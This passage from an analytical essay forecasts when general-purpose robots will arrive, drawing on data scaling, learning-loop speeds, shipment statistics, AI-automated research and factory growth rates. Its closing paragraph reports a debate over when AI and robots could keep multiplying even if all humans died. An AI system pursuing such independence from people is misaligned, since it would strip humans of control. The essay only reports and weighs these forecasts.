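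Continued doubling would soon require a large workforce. The doubling from 438 million to 876 million hours would add about 18 million hours a week, which is full-time work for 450,000 people wearing recording devices. If each hour cost $10, that doubling would cost $4.4 billion. The largest AI companies could afford this, but they would also have to find 450,000 people whose work was varied enough to be worth recording.

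Training would have to speed up too. Generalist's systems for GEN-0 could take in 6.85 years of recordings per day. At that speed, a single pass through 100,000 years of data would take 40 years.

### If loops are too slow

Under the learning-loop explanation, the date depends on how long a robot takes to master a task and how many tasks need separate practice. During Xiaomi's four months of work on inserting a nut, the failure rate halved about every 1.75 months. At that pace, raising the success rate from 80% to 99% would take about seven and a half months.

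If a household robot had to master 1,000 tasks this way, a single team would need more than 600 years, and 100 teams working in parallel would need about six. If better simulators and testing without robots made each halving four times as fast, the 100 teams would finish in about a year and a half.

The 1,000 is only a round number and could be far too high. Practice on one task may help with others, and π0.7 combined the skills of several specialist policies in one model. Levine also describes a quicker way to teach. Once π0.5 was good enough, people could improve it by telling it what to do next, such as to put a cup in the sink, instead of steering its arms.

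Faster control loops would change the forecast dates less. A robot can do most chores slowly, so quicker cameras and chips would mainly let robots take on jobs involving objects in motion sooner.

### If a principle is missing

If robots learn slowly because the necessary principles are undiscovered, they could improve slowly for years and then advance quickly after a discovery. Today's progress curves are therefore weak evidence of when that advance might come, and the best guide is how long earlier discoveries took.

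Brooks estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a new research idea needs 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Mass adoption typically takes at least another 20 years for software and longer for hardware. For example, Brooks heard a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987 and rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. By August 2026, Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars.

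By this rule, an idea from 2027 would lead to convincing demonstrations between 2037 and 2047, and to mass adoption after 2057. The wait is shorter if the idea already exists. LeCun published his design for planning with a world model in 2022, so the rule gives demonstrations between 2032 and 2042.

Brooks's intervals come from a handful of examples, and one in his own scorecard is much shorter. He counts 2023 as the year language models became AI's next big thing, six years after the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. But he also traces language models back to a 1943 model of the neuron, which makes the wait 80 years, so the rule depends heavily on when one starts counting.

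### How earlier forecasts have done

Brooks has the longest public forecasting record of the people in the table. Most of his 2018 predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. In July he declared two of them correct 18 months early. These were that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, or routinely carry parcels from a van into a house, before 2028. He had not seen a reliable demonstration of even one care task, such as helping someone out of bed.

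"No earlier than" predictions are easier to get right than they look, because "no earlier than 2028" is correct whether the robot arrives in 2029, in 2060 or never. Brooks's record is good evidence that robotics has not moved faster than he expected, but it doesn't show that he knows when the robots will arrive. His riskier predictions can't be checked yet. He expects dexterous hands to be generally available between 2030 and 2040, but expects the dexterity of robots in use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

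Brooks also wrote in July that no laboratory had shown a robot that could get around almost any American home. Two months later, Figure tested its robots in 30 rented homes. This is progress towards meeting his definition, but the trials covered only three chores and did not specifically test the steps and narrow gaps between furniture he had in mind.

Sceptics have been less reliable about particular tasks. In September 2025 Goldberg said that no robot could change a light bulb. In 2026 robots from two teams screwed one in, with mixed success. Physical Intelligence's robots did most of Holson's Olympic events within three months of the list's publication.

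The boldest predictions are far from coming true. In 2025 venture capitalists told Brooks that humanoids would take over most human jobs within two years. With nine months left, companies have shipped only tens of thousands.

### Humanoids shipped and humanoids at work

Research firms disagree about how many humanoid robots shipped in 2025. Omdia counted roughly 13,000 worldwide (Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*), while IDC counted about 18,000 (CGTN, 2026). IDC put the year's revenue at about $440 million. Musk has said that Tesla's humanoid could bring in $30 trillion, nearly 70,000 times as much.

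Shipments then rose steeply. Estimates for the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 (Smart Analytics Global, reported by GDN Online) to nearly 25,000 (IDC, reported in Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). Counterpoint Research counted over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

Most of these robots don't do the work the forecasts describe. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, performance, research and data production made up over 60% of shipments in the first half of the year. Manufacturing made up 13%, and warehousing and logistics 5%, or about 4,000 robots together. Some of these are probably in pilot projects, so fewer are likely to be doing paid industrial work. Growth in the third quarter came mainly from shops, theme parks and other public places.

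TechNode (2026) gives a very different breakdown, with industrial and commercial uses making up over 70% of the 19,100. The two counts may be compatible if "commercial" includes robots that greet or entertain shoppers.

Forecasts of shipments have been too low. In April, TrendForce's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026) predicted that China's output would at most roughly double this year. Chinese companies make nearly all humanoids, and by September Counterpoint's worldwide total was already more than twice IDC's figure for all of 2025.

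IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that companies will ship over 510,000 humanoid robots a year by 2030, with shipments growing nearly 95% a year. At that rate, they would ship about a million worldwide between 2026 and 2030. Brooks cites a chief executive who promised robots in 10% of US households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots, or 13 times that worldwide total.

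Humanoid shipments are also an imperfect measure of general-purpose robots. They leave out fixed arms, such as the ones that Dream-1 controls, and include humanoids that only perform dance routines.

### If AI automates the research

AI that does its own research could bring all these dates forward. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. As evidence that AI already speeds up its own development, Patel cites the evaluation group METR, which found that Anthropic makes progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year ago and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

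Erdil sees a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AI will improve itself by many orders of magnitude without more chips or real-world data. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who took part in the same discussion, puts the chance above 50%. He expects AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly after that.

If Kokotajlo is right, a data shortage could end without much new data. In the earlier calculation from Xiaomi's results, doubling the scaling exponent cut the data needed for 99% success from 800 million hours to 4 million. At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist could collect 4 million hours in under seven years, compared with about 1,500 years for 800 million.

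AI could also make better use of existing recordings. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study of language models in which better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better network designs did. Most of the improvement in public datasets came from filtering and synthetic data, which AI researchers can work on without expertise in any other field. The Qwen team found that robot datasets also need a lot of filtering.

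Patel's argument assumes that a computer can check the results of AI research, such as a language model's error on text it hasn't seen. Cindy Wu replies that defining a good measure is most of the work. That objection is stronger for robots. In Cowling's experiment, the policy with the lowest prediction error hardly moved the arm. An automated researcher would therefore still need physical trials or a very good simulator.

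Physical trials limit how much automated research can speed up the learning loop. Suppose they take half of each cycle and AI does everything else ten times as fast. The cycle then takes 55% as long as before, so the robot improves less than twice as fast. If simulation had already reduced physical trials to a tenth of the cycle, the same AI would make the cycle about five times as fast.

The search for a missing principle could change the most, because much of Brooks's 10 to 20 years consists of people trying ideas. Patel relays the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism. AI that persistently combines known ideas might make such inventions sooner. But the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that current systems can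 discover profound new fields of mathematics. If robotics needs a comparably profound new idea, combining known ideas faster may not be enough.

### How fast factories can grow

Even with better software, companies would still have to build the robots. Suppose that replacing most manual labour takes a billion of them. If shipments grow by 95% a year from the 510,000 that IDC forecasts for 2030, and we ignore robots that wear out, companies would produce the billionth in about 2040, which happens to be Erdil's median for full automation.

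Such growth would be extraordinary. Brooks calculates that SpaceX increased its Falcon 9 launches by 38% a year for eight years, which he considers very fast for a complex technology. At that rate from 2030, the billionth robot would arrive around 2050.

Robots could speed up their own production by working in the factories, mines and power plants that supply it. Growth would then depend on how long a set of robots and machines takes to produce another set. Going from a million robots to a billion takes ten doublings, which would take ten years at one doubling a year, or two and a half years at one every three months. AI engineers could shorten the doubling time by designing simpler robots and better production lines, but construction, mining and shipping would still take time.

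At the extreme, AI and robots could keep increasing their own numbers even if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR considers this ability nearly imminent, while Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI, thinks AI and robots may never have it. They also discuss tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled workers have never written down. If running a chip factory or a mine depends on a lot of it, robots would have to learn it from people or by trial and error on site, because even a very capable AI could not get it from text alone.
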